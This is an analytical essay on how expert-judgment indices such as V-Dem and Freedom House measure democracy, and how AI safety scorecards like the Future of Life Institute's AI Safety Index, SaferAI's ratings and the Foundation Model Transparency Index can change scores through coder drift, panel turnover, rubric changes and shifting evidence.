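# Expert-judgment indices of AI risk: lessons from the measurement of democracy

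## What an expert-judgment index measures and why its scores can mislead

An expert-judgment index is a score built from experts' ratings of cases, such as countries or companies, on stated questions. Political scientists have used such indices for decades to compare levels of democracy across countries. Several organisations have recently begun to grade AI companies, or the danger that AI poses to society, in much the same way. Both lead to headlines that the world's democracies, or the leading AI companies, got worse this year.

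The scores may have fallen because the democracies or the companies got worse. They may also have fallen because the experts became stricter, or because the organisers replaced some of the experts, rewrote the questions, or handed over different documents. Readers can't tell from the published number which of these happened.

### What the experts rate

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg) uses the example of legislative oversight to explain why it needs experts. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but it takes people who know the country well to judge whether it does so in practice. The legal right is a countable indicator, which a fact settles, while the practice is a judged indicator, which needs an expert's evaluation. In AI, whether a company published a safety report is countable,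 and the credibility of its safety plan is judged.

Countable indicators are easier to check, but they can miss some kinds of democratic decline. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives voter intimidation and self-censorship by journalists as examples.

Behind a judged indicator lies a latent trait, a quality such as judicial independence or a company's safety practice that nobody can observe directly. Coders, the people who assign the ratings, see only traces of it. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, illustrate the difficulty with a question on whether citizens are free from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to eliminate opponents. Coders pick one of five answers, which in shortened form are:

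- 0: the killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them;
- 1: the killings are frequent, and top leaders do not actively work to prevent them;
- 2: the killings are occasional, and top leaders typically do not incite or approve them;
- 3: there are a few isolated killings, which top leaders do not incite or approve;
- 4: there are no political killings.

Coders cannot look up the answer, partly because many states hide such killings. The scale is also ordinal, meaning the grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the step from 0 to 1 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4.

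Coders also differ in their thresholds, the points on the latent trait where they decide one grade ends and the next begins. As Pemstein and colleagues put it, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" When two coders perceive a case alike but grade it differently because their thresholds differ, this is called differential item functioning (DIF). It can affect even the top grade, since two coders who both know of no killings in a given year may disagree about whether the government fully respects its citizens' lives. Conversely, five coders can all give a 3 and still hold rather different views of the country.

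Coders also differ in reliability, meaning how closely their ratings follow the trait rather than varying at random. V-Dem jointly estimates thresholds and reliability using an item response theory (IRT) model, a statistical tool from educational testing. Organisers then usually combine many indicators into a single number, called a composite index, using a weighting rule.

### Three democracy indices and the decline they show

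V-Dem is the largest of the three best-known projects. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), it has recruited more than 5,000 experts, most of them academics. It aims to have at least five experts answer each question that requires judgment, for every country and year, with three of every five being nationals or permanent residents of that country.

Freedom House, an American non-profit, has run its annual survey in roughly its present form since 1972. For the latest edition (Freedom House, 2026), 134 analysts proposed scores of 0 to 4 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. The analysts then defended their scores in meetings with staff and 28 outside advisers until the group reached a consensus.

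Polity is the least current of the three. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* codes how political authority works in 167 countries from 1800 to 2018, on a scale from -10 to 10 (as described by Our World in Data). A single judgement can change a country's score a good deal. In 2016 the Center reclassified political competition in the United States as factional, and that change alone lowered the country's score to +8.

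V-Dem and Freedom House both find a long decline. V-Dem's annual summary, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), leads with the statement that "Democracy is back to 1978 levels for the average global citizen" and puts 74% of the world's people in autocracies. The "average global citizen" figure weights countries by population, so India, China and the United States dominate the result. When every country counts equally, the same ratings put the world back only to its 1995 level, 10% below the 2012 peak. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as the 20th consecutive year of decline, with 54 countries losing points and 35 gaining them.

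Some people doubt that the fall is as large as the experts' scores suggest. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built an index from countable facts. Baron and colleagues show that for Turkey after 2012, this index stayed almost level while V-Dem's score dropped sharply.

### Five sources of a change in score

A score can change between two editions for five reasons: the cases themselves changed, the coders' standards drifted, the panel's membership changed, the indicators or rubric changed, or the available evidence changed.

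Readers assume that a change in a country's score reflects a real change in the country rather than in how coders judge it, and sometimes they are clearly right. Guinea-Bissau's score fell 8 points on Freedom House's 100-point scale in 2025, after armed men stormed the election commission's office, destroyed ballots and ended the count in a coup.

Coder drift is a change over time in the standards that coders apply. Freedom House counters it by having analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only when a real-world development justifies doing so. But this means an old mistake can survive for years because no event prompts anyone to revisit it, and scores may be slow to reflect gradual changes.

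Panel turnover is the replacement of some coders by others. V-Dem has had to recruit repeatedly to replace experts who leave and to staff new surveys. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that people who rate different periods may apply different standards for the same grade. They therefore adjust the model's starting assumptions by the average gap between newer and longer-serving coders in years that both groups rated. Freedom House's panel also changes. It had 132 analysts and around 40 advisers for the 2025 edition, with over a quarter fewer advisers than the year before.

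Organisers also change the questions. In 2018 Freedom House dropped an item that had given points to traditional monarchies which consulted the public but had no parties or significant elections, and moved the matter elsewhere in its method. It also makes modest updates "to adapt to evolving ideas about political rights and civil liberties", and introduces them slowly so that years stay comparable. Nord and colleagues note that V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, including scores for past years. A difference between a country's score in last year's report and its score in this year's may therefore come from the recalculation. Taking both scores from the same edition avoids this problem.

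Changed evidence is the easiest of the five to overlook. Coders with fixed standards will still change their grades if they see different documents. A leaked memo can lower a company's grade for conduct that is years old, and a government that silences reporters may avoid a lower grade by keeping its killings out of the record.

### A company that stands still

An invented example shows how much these causes can change a score when nothing real has changed. Suppose that a company's plan for handling a dangerous model stays at 60 on a hidden scale from 0 to 100 for two years. Five reviewers grade the plan, and each gives it a 3 if it lies above their own threshold and a 2 if it doesn't. In the first year the thresholds are 50, 55, 58, 62 and 70, so three reviewers give a 3, two give a 2, and the average is 2.6.

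In the second year four things happen, and the table adds them one at a time.

| What happens | Grades for the plan | Company's score |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.60 |
| Coder drift: every reviewer raises their threshold by 4 points | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.40 |
| Panel turnover: the most lenient reviewer leaves, and a new one arrives with a threshold of 65 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.20 |
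| Changed indicators: the organiser adds a second question, worth a quarter of the score, on which everyone gives the company a 1 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1.90 |
| Changed evidence: the company stops answering the organiser's questionnaire, and its plan now looks like a 57 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 |

That is a fall from C+ to C- on the American grading scale. The only thing the company did worse was decline to fill in a form. Even if its plan had really improved, from 60 to 63, the score would have fallen to 1.90.

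The split between causes also depends on the order in which they are counted, because the causes interact. If the change in evidence comes first, it accounts for 0.20 of the fall instead of the 0.15 shown in the table, and the new question accounts for 0.25 instead of 0.30. The total stays the same. An organiser who wants to say how much of a fall came from each cause has to choose an order or average over several, and should tell readers which.

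### Random error and shared error

Coppedge and colleagues distinguish random errors, which make an estimate less precise, from systematic errors, which bias it. A coder makes a random error by misreading a question, forgetting an event or clicking the wrong box. The important systematic errors here are those that coders share, which push their ratings in the same direction. More reviewers would help with the random errors but not with the shared ones.

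Suppose each coder's grade is the true value plus an error *b* that all coders share and a personal error, independent of everyone else's, that is typically of size *s*. Averaging the grades of *n* coders typically reduces the personal error to *s* divided by the square root of *n*, but leaves the shared error at *b*. If *s* is 0.8 of a grade and *b* is 0.2, the amount by which drift lowered the invented company's score, the remaining personal error is typically about 0.36 with five coders, 0.18 with twenty and 0.08 with a hundred. The shared error is 0.2 in every case, so a larger panel makes the average more precise without removing that error.

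Shared error is also hard to detect from the data alone. The usual warning sign is disagreement among coders, which does not increase if they all become stricter by the same amount. Using V-Dem's margins of error, Nord and colleagues find that the fall in the country average since 2012 has been statistically significant since 2020. This is good evidence that the fall is not due to chance, but much weaker evidence that it is not due to a shared change in standards, because V-Dem's model gives each coder one set of thresholds for all years.

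Some groups of experts can share errors that other experts don't make. In V-Dem's own tests, Coppedge and colleagues found that experts rating their home country were consistently harsher than outsiders. Errors can also repeat within one person's work. Pemstein and colleagues point out that coders tend to judge a stable period as a block, and V-Dem's software lets them drag one grade across many years. If a coder misjudges a decade this way, the same error appears in all ten yearly scores, and averaging them does not remove it.

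The agreement between V-Dem and Freedom House is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be, because both rely on people who follow politics closely. Baron and colleagues list media narratives among the things that might sway such people. Whether those narratives have swayed them is an empirical question, and a possible bias does not show that the decline both indices report is false.

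### Why AI indices face the same problem

These problems are worse for AI indices, partly because their panels are small. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven prominent researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. One reviewer was new, and not every reviewer graded every area. If a newcomer to a panel of seven grades one point lower than the others, the average falls by 0.14 points. Prominent experts in the same field also probably read much of the same research and news, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

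The evidence behind the scores is another weak point. "Companies control what they disclose", the Future of Life Institute concedes, and this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In this edition, Elon Musk's company xAI skipped the institute's questionnaire for the first time, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Reviewers had other serious complaints about xAI, so the missing answers may explain little of the fall, but readers cannot tell how much from the published grade.

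A safety plan that looked adequate for the models of 2024 may look inadequate for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The law changes too: this year the institute gave reviewers a summary of new state legislation in California, New York and Illinois as background for their grading. Whether reviewers are wrong to mark an unchanged plan lower for reasons like these depends on the latent trait the index is meant to measure. If that trait is a company's practice, the lower mark is coder drift. But if it is practice relative to the danger of the company's current models, the lower mark is correct, because an unchanged plan gets worse as the models grow more capable. Organisers need to choose between these two traits, in writing, before the reviewers start.

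## How current indices grade AI companies

AI indices measure different traits. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nearly everything a company does about risk, and outside experts assign the grades. Staff at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, score a single document per company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by university researchers, counts the facts a company discloses.

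### The AI Safety Index, from evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff chose nine companies, mainly because they had highly ranked models on a public leaderboard in April and were still investing in new ones. The staff also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

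The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public, such as policies, test results and news reports. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
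| Current Harms | 9 | safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | published plans for managing severe risks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
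| Information Sharing | 10 | voluntary commitments, incident reporting, stance on regulation | B+ (Anthropic) |

Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they had agreed to cover, without grading the individual indicators. A reviewer who gives a company a C for Current Harms has combined nine indicators into one judgement, using whatever weights seemed right. The grading sheets describe what each letter requires, so reviewers grade against a fixed standard rather than ranking the companies.

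The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' scores within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C in some domain came from three Cs or from a B, a C and a D. They also can't estimate how strict each reviewer is, which is the first step in how V-Dem models its coders' ratings.

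The overall letter grades are less precise than the scores. The institute appears to round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ (2.3) although it is closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 becomes an F although it is close to a D- (0.7). The institute's scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as a C, which is consistent with rounding down, but the text beside it lists a C+.

Small disagreements also matter more at the bottom of the table. Most steps between letters are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer switching a company from D- to F would lower its overall score by about 0.017. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the order of those two isn't meaningful.

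### Is Existential Safety really the weakest domain?

The institute calls Existential Safety "the weakest domain industry-wide". Six of the nine companies got an F in it, and none got higher than a D+. But not every reviewer graded every domain, so part of the difference between domains may come from who graded them.

Suppose a typical reviewer would give a company a C (2.0) in each of two domains. If three typical reviewers grade the first domain, the company gets 2.0. If two typical reviewers and two who are a full letter stricter grade the second, it gets 1.5. The company looks half a letter worse in the second domain, although its practice is equally good in both.

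Reviewer strictness probably can't explain the whole result. Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety is about a full letter below its next-lowest domain grade, so for strictness alone to explain the gap, the reviewers in that domain would all have to be about a letter stricter than the rest. Fortune (2025) also reported that every company got a D or an F in this domain in the previous edition, although the panel was mostly the same then.

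The standards also differ between domains. Under Information Sharing, a company can earn credit for signing the European Union's code of practice or for answering the institute's own survey. Existential Safety concerns credible plans for controlling systems that nobody has built yet. Low grades there may mean that companies are doing badly, that the task is very hard, or both. They are evidence that reviewers found no adequate plan, but not that companies neglect this domain more than the others.

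Missing evidence can count against a company with one reviewer and slightly in its favour with another. In their comments on Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

### What changed since the winter edition

The previous edition came out in December 2025. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators carried over from it, and the institute kept most of the panel, but four things changed:

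- The institute added two indicators, both under Current Harms. One covers how companies respond to major safety incidents, and the other covers military use of AI.
- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, joined the panel.
- Mistral joined the list as the ninth company.
- xAI stopped answering the survey.

Fortune reported that five of the eight companies answered in winter. Five also answered in summer, and xAI was not among them, so at least one company must have started answering in between.

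Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower letter grades in the later one, Meta got a higher grade, and the other three stayed the same. Nobody can say how much the new indicators contributed to these changes, because reviewers choose their own weights. If every indicator in the domain counted equally, the two new ones would make up less than 4% of the overall score, but a reviewer who felt strongly about military use could give it much more weight.

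The reviewers' use of the military indicator is a little worrying because they explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral seek defence work. The reviewers may have had good reasons to single out Anthropic, such as a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran. But an indicator that affects only one company's grade does little to help compare nine companies.

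### Limits that the institute states

The institute is fairly open about the weaknesses of its method. It cannot verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some important information is almost never public, such as how much a company spends on preventing model theft. Because the institute focuses on documented practices, it may also undervalue a company's safety culture.

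It also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes grades less consistent across reviewers and domains. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce but would stop a specialist from reacting to something the organisers had not foreseen.

The most specific criticism comes from a reviewer on the panel, who called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm" because it relies heavily on benchmarks. The institute agrees and wants readers to treat good benchmark results as a minimum. It plans to cover more harms that are difficult to measure, such as AI-associated psychosis and effects on education.

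### SaferAI: scoring what companies have promised

Many of these difficulties are smaller when an index covers less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It leaves out research papers, test results and actual conduct.

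The 65 criteria used to grade companies' risk management frameworks draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for example, requires a framework to state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 50% means decent coverage with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

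For SaferAI's ratings, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and a second scored the other group. Two more then reviewed everything. The weights are fixed and public, and SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies). A reader who thinks Google DeepMind deserved a higher score on some criterion can look up the reasoning for that score and dispute it. Readers of the AI Safety Index can't do this, because they see only averages and selected comments.

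Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median is 18%, and Cohere scores lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provisions found across the 12 frameworks would score 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting provisions that others already have.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A framework written with help from the people who set the criteria would probably fit those criteria well even if the scoring was fair, so G42's third place is less informative.

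Under this design, a good score is weak evidence of how a company behaves. A company can earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch anything. It can also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

Comparisons over time also need care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings than in its October 2024 ratings. But SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and other documents in between, so the lower scores don't show that either company weakened its policy. The paper's score for Anthropic is also based on the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

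### The Foundation Model Transparency Index: counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a checklist of countable facts. It checks whether 13 developers of large general-purpose models disclose 100 pieces of information, such as the size of the training data or the terms of use, and gives one point for each disclosure.

Two team members scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. If they had ticked boxes at random, at the same overall rate, they would have agreed on about 57%. Agreement this far above chance shows that random error is small. It's weaker evidence against shared error, because both scorers belong to the team that wrote the criteria.

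The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's news item *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as an industry-wide decline, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined. But only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged from 2024. The team adapted another 36 from old indicators, and 55 are new.

Some of the new indicators are stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others are more lenient. A company can now earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

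The list of companies changed as well, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of how much that mattered:

| Companies in the average | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 58 | |
| The nine of them that stayed, in 2024 | about 55 | about -3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 | -5 to -6 |
| Those nine plus four newcomers, in 2025 | 41 | -8.5 |

About half of the fall in the average score comes from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The companies that stayed in the index lost only 5 to 6 points, about a third of the overall fall.

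Even this smaller fall has several causes. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the team searched for their disclosures, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points. The scores of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points on average. Leaving out Mistral is a bit generous to the industry, since refusing to report is a form of secrecy, and the company had also moved from an open model to a closed one.

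Wan and colleagues list the new indicators among the possible causes of the fall but do not separate their effect. The table doesn't put a limit on that effect either, because the newcomers might also have scored higher under the old indicators. Scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators as well would show how much the new indicators contributed.

But a stricter checklist can't easily explain why IBM rose by 31 points and the enterprise AI company Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

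There's also good evidence, independent of the checklist, that companies disclosed less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. I think we can conclude that many companies became less willing to disclose information, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

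### Four indices side by side

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, is the simplest of the four. Its seven categories have published weights, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Having a single author rules out panel turnover and disagreement between coders, but it also means there is no second coder to reveal any drift in the author's standards. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the models and policies of 2026.

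Five companies appear in all four indices. The AI Lab Watch scores date from July 2025.

| Company | AI Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI (%) | AI Lab Watch (%) | Transparency Index (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 27 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 17 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 | 21 | 41 (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 5 | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 3 | 14 |

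Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all four indices, but the order in between varies. SaferAI places Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the other three place Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling and monitoring risks, while the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also count factors such as safety research. Both rankings can be right, since a company can do a lot of safety research while making few commitments.

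The indices share evidence, so their agreement about first and last place is less impressive than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for Existential Safety. All four indices depend heavily on what companies disclose, which favours companies that publish a lot.

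### How companies have responded

Companies have the most say in the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond, though discussions often lasted longer. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 disclosures each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. The procedure catches real mistakes, but it also rewards companies that put effort into the index. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost all its answers like the examples in the team's template.

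Some companies object to the idea that more disclosure is always better. Google argued that publishing how much computing power it used would help competitors and could help attackers reverse-engineer its models. The team accepts that there are trade-offs, and usually awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. On measures against model theft, it replies that companies can disclose what the indicator requires with little or no loss of security, as Google and Anthropic both did.

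Other companies did not take part at all. One told the team that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said that its staff were too busy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar criticism about military use before the AI Safety Index appeared. Asked about the strike in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military.

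### Ranking first and being safe

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, experts gave Anthropic the highest grades of nine companies, a C+ overall and a D+ for Existential Safety. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, overstates this result by introducing Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) more accurately describes the scores as a way to compare how vendors govern themselves, not as a certificate that any model is safe.

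Anthropic ranked ahead of eight competitors in the index, but reviewers thought it still fell short of what its technology requires. According to the Future of Life Institute, several of them described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI and risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another comment was that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by weakening its own. The company had replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse that change.

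## Comparing expert scores with countable facts

Countable facts offer an outside check on errors that experts share. If governments around the world are undermining democracy, election results, constitutions and records of jailed journalists should show some sign of it. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked for such signs and found few. Other political scientists replied that the paper had used the wrong indicators.

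### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng use a fairly narrow definition of democracy, centred on free and fair elections whose losers accept the result. They focus on elections because leaders who ban opposition parties or take control of the media usually do so to stay in power. If more leaders were succeeding, incumbents should be losing elections less often.

They drew mostly on existing datasets, which cover most of the world from 1980 to about 2020.

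| Countable indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Incumbent party lost the latest election | More common from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Generally fell over the whole period |
| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 after a slight rise |
| Opposition parties can compete and voters have a choice (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
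| Suspended elections, boycotts and broken term limits | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Spread after the Cold War; term limits then levelled off, and the other two kept rising slightly |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

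Between 2000 and 2018, incumbents reached a term limit 234 times. They seriously tried to evade it in 60 of those cases (26%) and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes. The number of jailed journalists is the only indicator that clearly got worse, and Little and Meng are unsure how to interpret it alongside the fall in murders of journalists. Governments that control the courts may have less need to kill their critics because they can jail them instead.

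They also averaged 12 variables into a composite index, leaving out attacks on journalists and attempts to evade term limits. This index rose steeply at the end of the Cold War, then more slowly, and was close to its highest level in 2020. But the expert scores turned downwards. According to *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024), V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Freedom House's average, converted to the same scale, fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022.

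A stable average could hide large declines in some countries behind large gains in others. Little and Meng checked for this and found that fewer countries had big changes in either direction than in earlier decades. Weighting countries by population makes their index fall from about 2018, but most of that decline comes from India and China.

### Stricter coders or subtler leaders?

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the expert scores and the counts, and build a simple mathematical model of each. One is coder drift. In this model the error that coders share can differ from year to year. Once averaging has removed most of their personal errors, what remains is:

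*change in average score = change in democracy + change in shared error*

Experts who have always been too harsh by the same amount can still measure change correctly, but if they all become harsher over time, their ratings fall just as they would in a real decline. V-Dem's fall of 0.037 since 2012 could be entirely real, entirely a change in the experts' standards, or any mixture of the two. No statistical model can distinguish these possibilities from the ratings alone, because they all produce the same ratings.

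The shared error can change even if coders are careful and every news report is true. Suppose half of a government's acts are democratic and half are undemocratic. Reporters cover all of the democratic acts, which the government advertises, but only half of the undemocratic ones. A coder who takes the news at face value sees two democratic acts for every undemocratic one and rates the country at 0.67. Smartphones then help reporters cover 80% of the undemocratic acts, and the rating falls to 0.56, although the government's behavior has not changed. The new rating is closer to the true value of 0.5, but the decline is false because the earlier rating was more inflated.

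Coders may also want their country to fit a global story of decline. In the model, this wish distorts ratings most when coders are least certain, so it probably affects indicators based on judgment more than countable ones.

Little and Meng's evidence for this is suggestive at best. Among countries with at least one reported attack on democracy, the average number of reported attacks more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. News coverage and academic articles about democratic decline also increased sharply. But journalists may have reported more attacks because more occurred.

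The other explanation is that leaders have moved from blatant methods, such as banning parties, to subtle ones that experts notice and counts miss. In this model, a leader chooses how much of each to use. Both kinds help to win votes and both have costs, including a penalty when someone reports them, which happens more often with blatant acts. The result depends on what has changed in the world:

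- If the penalty for exposed violations rises, leaders commit fewer violations overall, though they may use more subtle ones.
- If reporters get better at exposing subtle violations, leaders use fewer of those and more blatant ones, and the total falls.
- If subtle violations become easier, leaders use more of them and fewer blatant ones, and the total rises.

Undemocratic conduct increases overall only if subtle violations become easier. That should also help incumbents win more often and by larger margins, but they haven't. Little and Meng conclude that coder bias probably explains at least some of the gap between expert scores and countable facts.

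Little and Meng acknowledge a weak point in this argument. Election results depend on a leader's popularity as well as on cheating. An incumbent who would once have won an honest election with 52% might now be heading for 46%, and cheat their way back to 52%. The result would be the same even though the election was much less fair. They know of no evidence that incumbents have become less popular, but counts of election results can't rule it out.

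### V-Dem's reply: the counts miss too much

Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other political scientists, including V-Dem's director, wrote the most detailed reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that elected leaders now mostly weaken democracy by gradually concentrating power at the expense of courts, the press and civil society. Little and Meng's index contains almost nothing about these. In V-Dem's data, the indicators for censorship and repression of civil society are among those that worsen most often, while election indicators such as vote buying worsen least often. On this view, the counts and the expert scores may both be right, because they measure different things.

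Many of the counts also have a low ceiling. One gives a legislature the top score for competitiveness if the largest party has less than 75% of the seats, so a ruling party could rig elections to raise its share from 45% to 70% without lowering the score.

Missing data makes this worse. China got a perfect score on Little and Meng's index every year from 1982 to 2017. That includes 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, for which V-Dem gave it 0.10. Only four of the index's 12 indicators had data for China, and China did well on all four because its constitution had the right rules. Turkey's highest score on the index was for 1980, the year its army seized power.

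Little and Meng had warned readers not to use the index for individual countries. That is a reasonable defence against the examples of China and Turkey, since random errors tend to cancel out in a global average. But errors from missing data don't cancel out if the gaps are concentrated in certain kinds of country. Knutsen and colleagues found that data is more often missing for less democratic countries, and for countries whose V-Dem scores are falling. The finding about falling scores is a bit circular, because it relies on the scores in dispute. Still, much of the decline that experts report is in undemocratic countries, where election data is most often missing. According to an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, 37 of the 52 countries whose Freedom House scores fell in 2023 were not rated Free.

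Counting also involves more judgment than it seems. Little and Meng took several indicators from NELDA, a dataset on elections. Two people separately coded about a fifth of its cases, and they agreed on 83% of answers on average, but on only 58% for the indicator with the least agreement.

A count can be a poor measure even when everyone agrees on it. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its official name, for example, but North Korea does and is a dictatorship. A count can also become less reliable once people know how it works. Researchers have looked for election fraud in the digits of reported results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. After the researchers published the method, officials could avoid detection by choosing digits at random.

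### Did V-Dem's coders become more pessimistic?

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for coder drift in V-Dem's own data. They accept that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct for drift if all of a country's coders became stricter at the same time.

Between 2012 and 2022, scores showed a statistically clear fall in 32 countries, a clear rise in 11, and no clear change in more than 100. If coders everywhere had become gloomier by the same amount, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Yearly changes also have not become more alike across countries.

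This is good evidence against a uniform shift in standards, but not against a bias that affects some countries more than others. In the example of the government with better news coverage, the rating fell by 0.11. If 95% of that government's acts had been democratic, the same improvement in coverage would have lowered its rating by less than 0.02. The bias is largest in countries in the middle of the scale, which is where Knutsen and colleagues find declines are most common. Real decline and a change in news coverage would both produce this pattern.

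V-Dem's coders see their old ratings every year and can change them, which allows another test. If coders had become stricter, some should have lowered earlier ratings that now seemed too generous. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions and found that coders had revised their ratings less than 1.4% of the time, with no consistent tendency towards lower scores.

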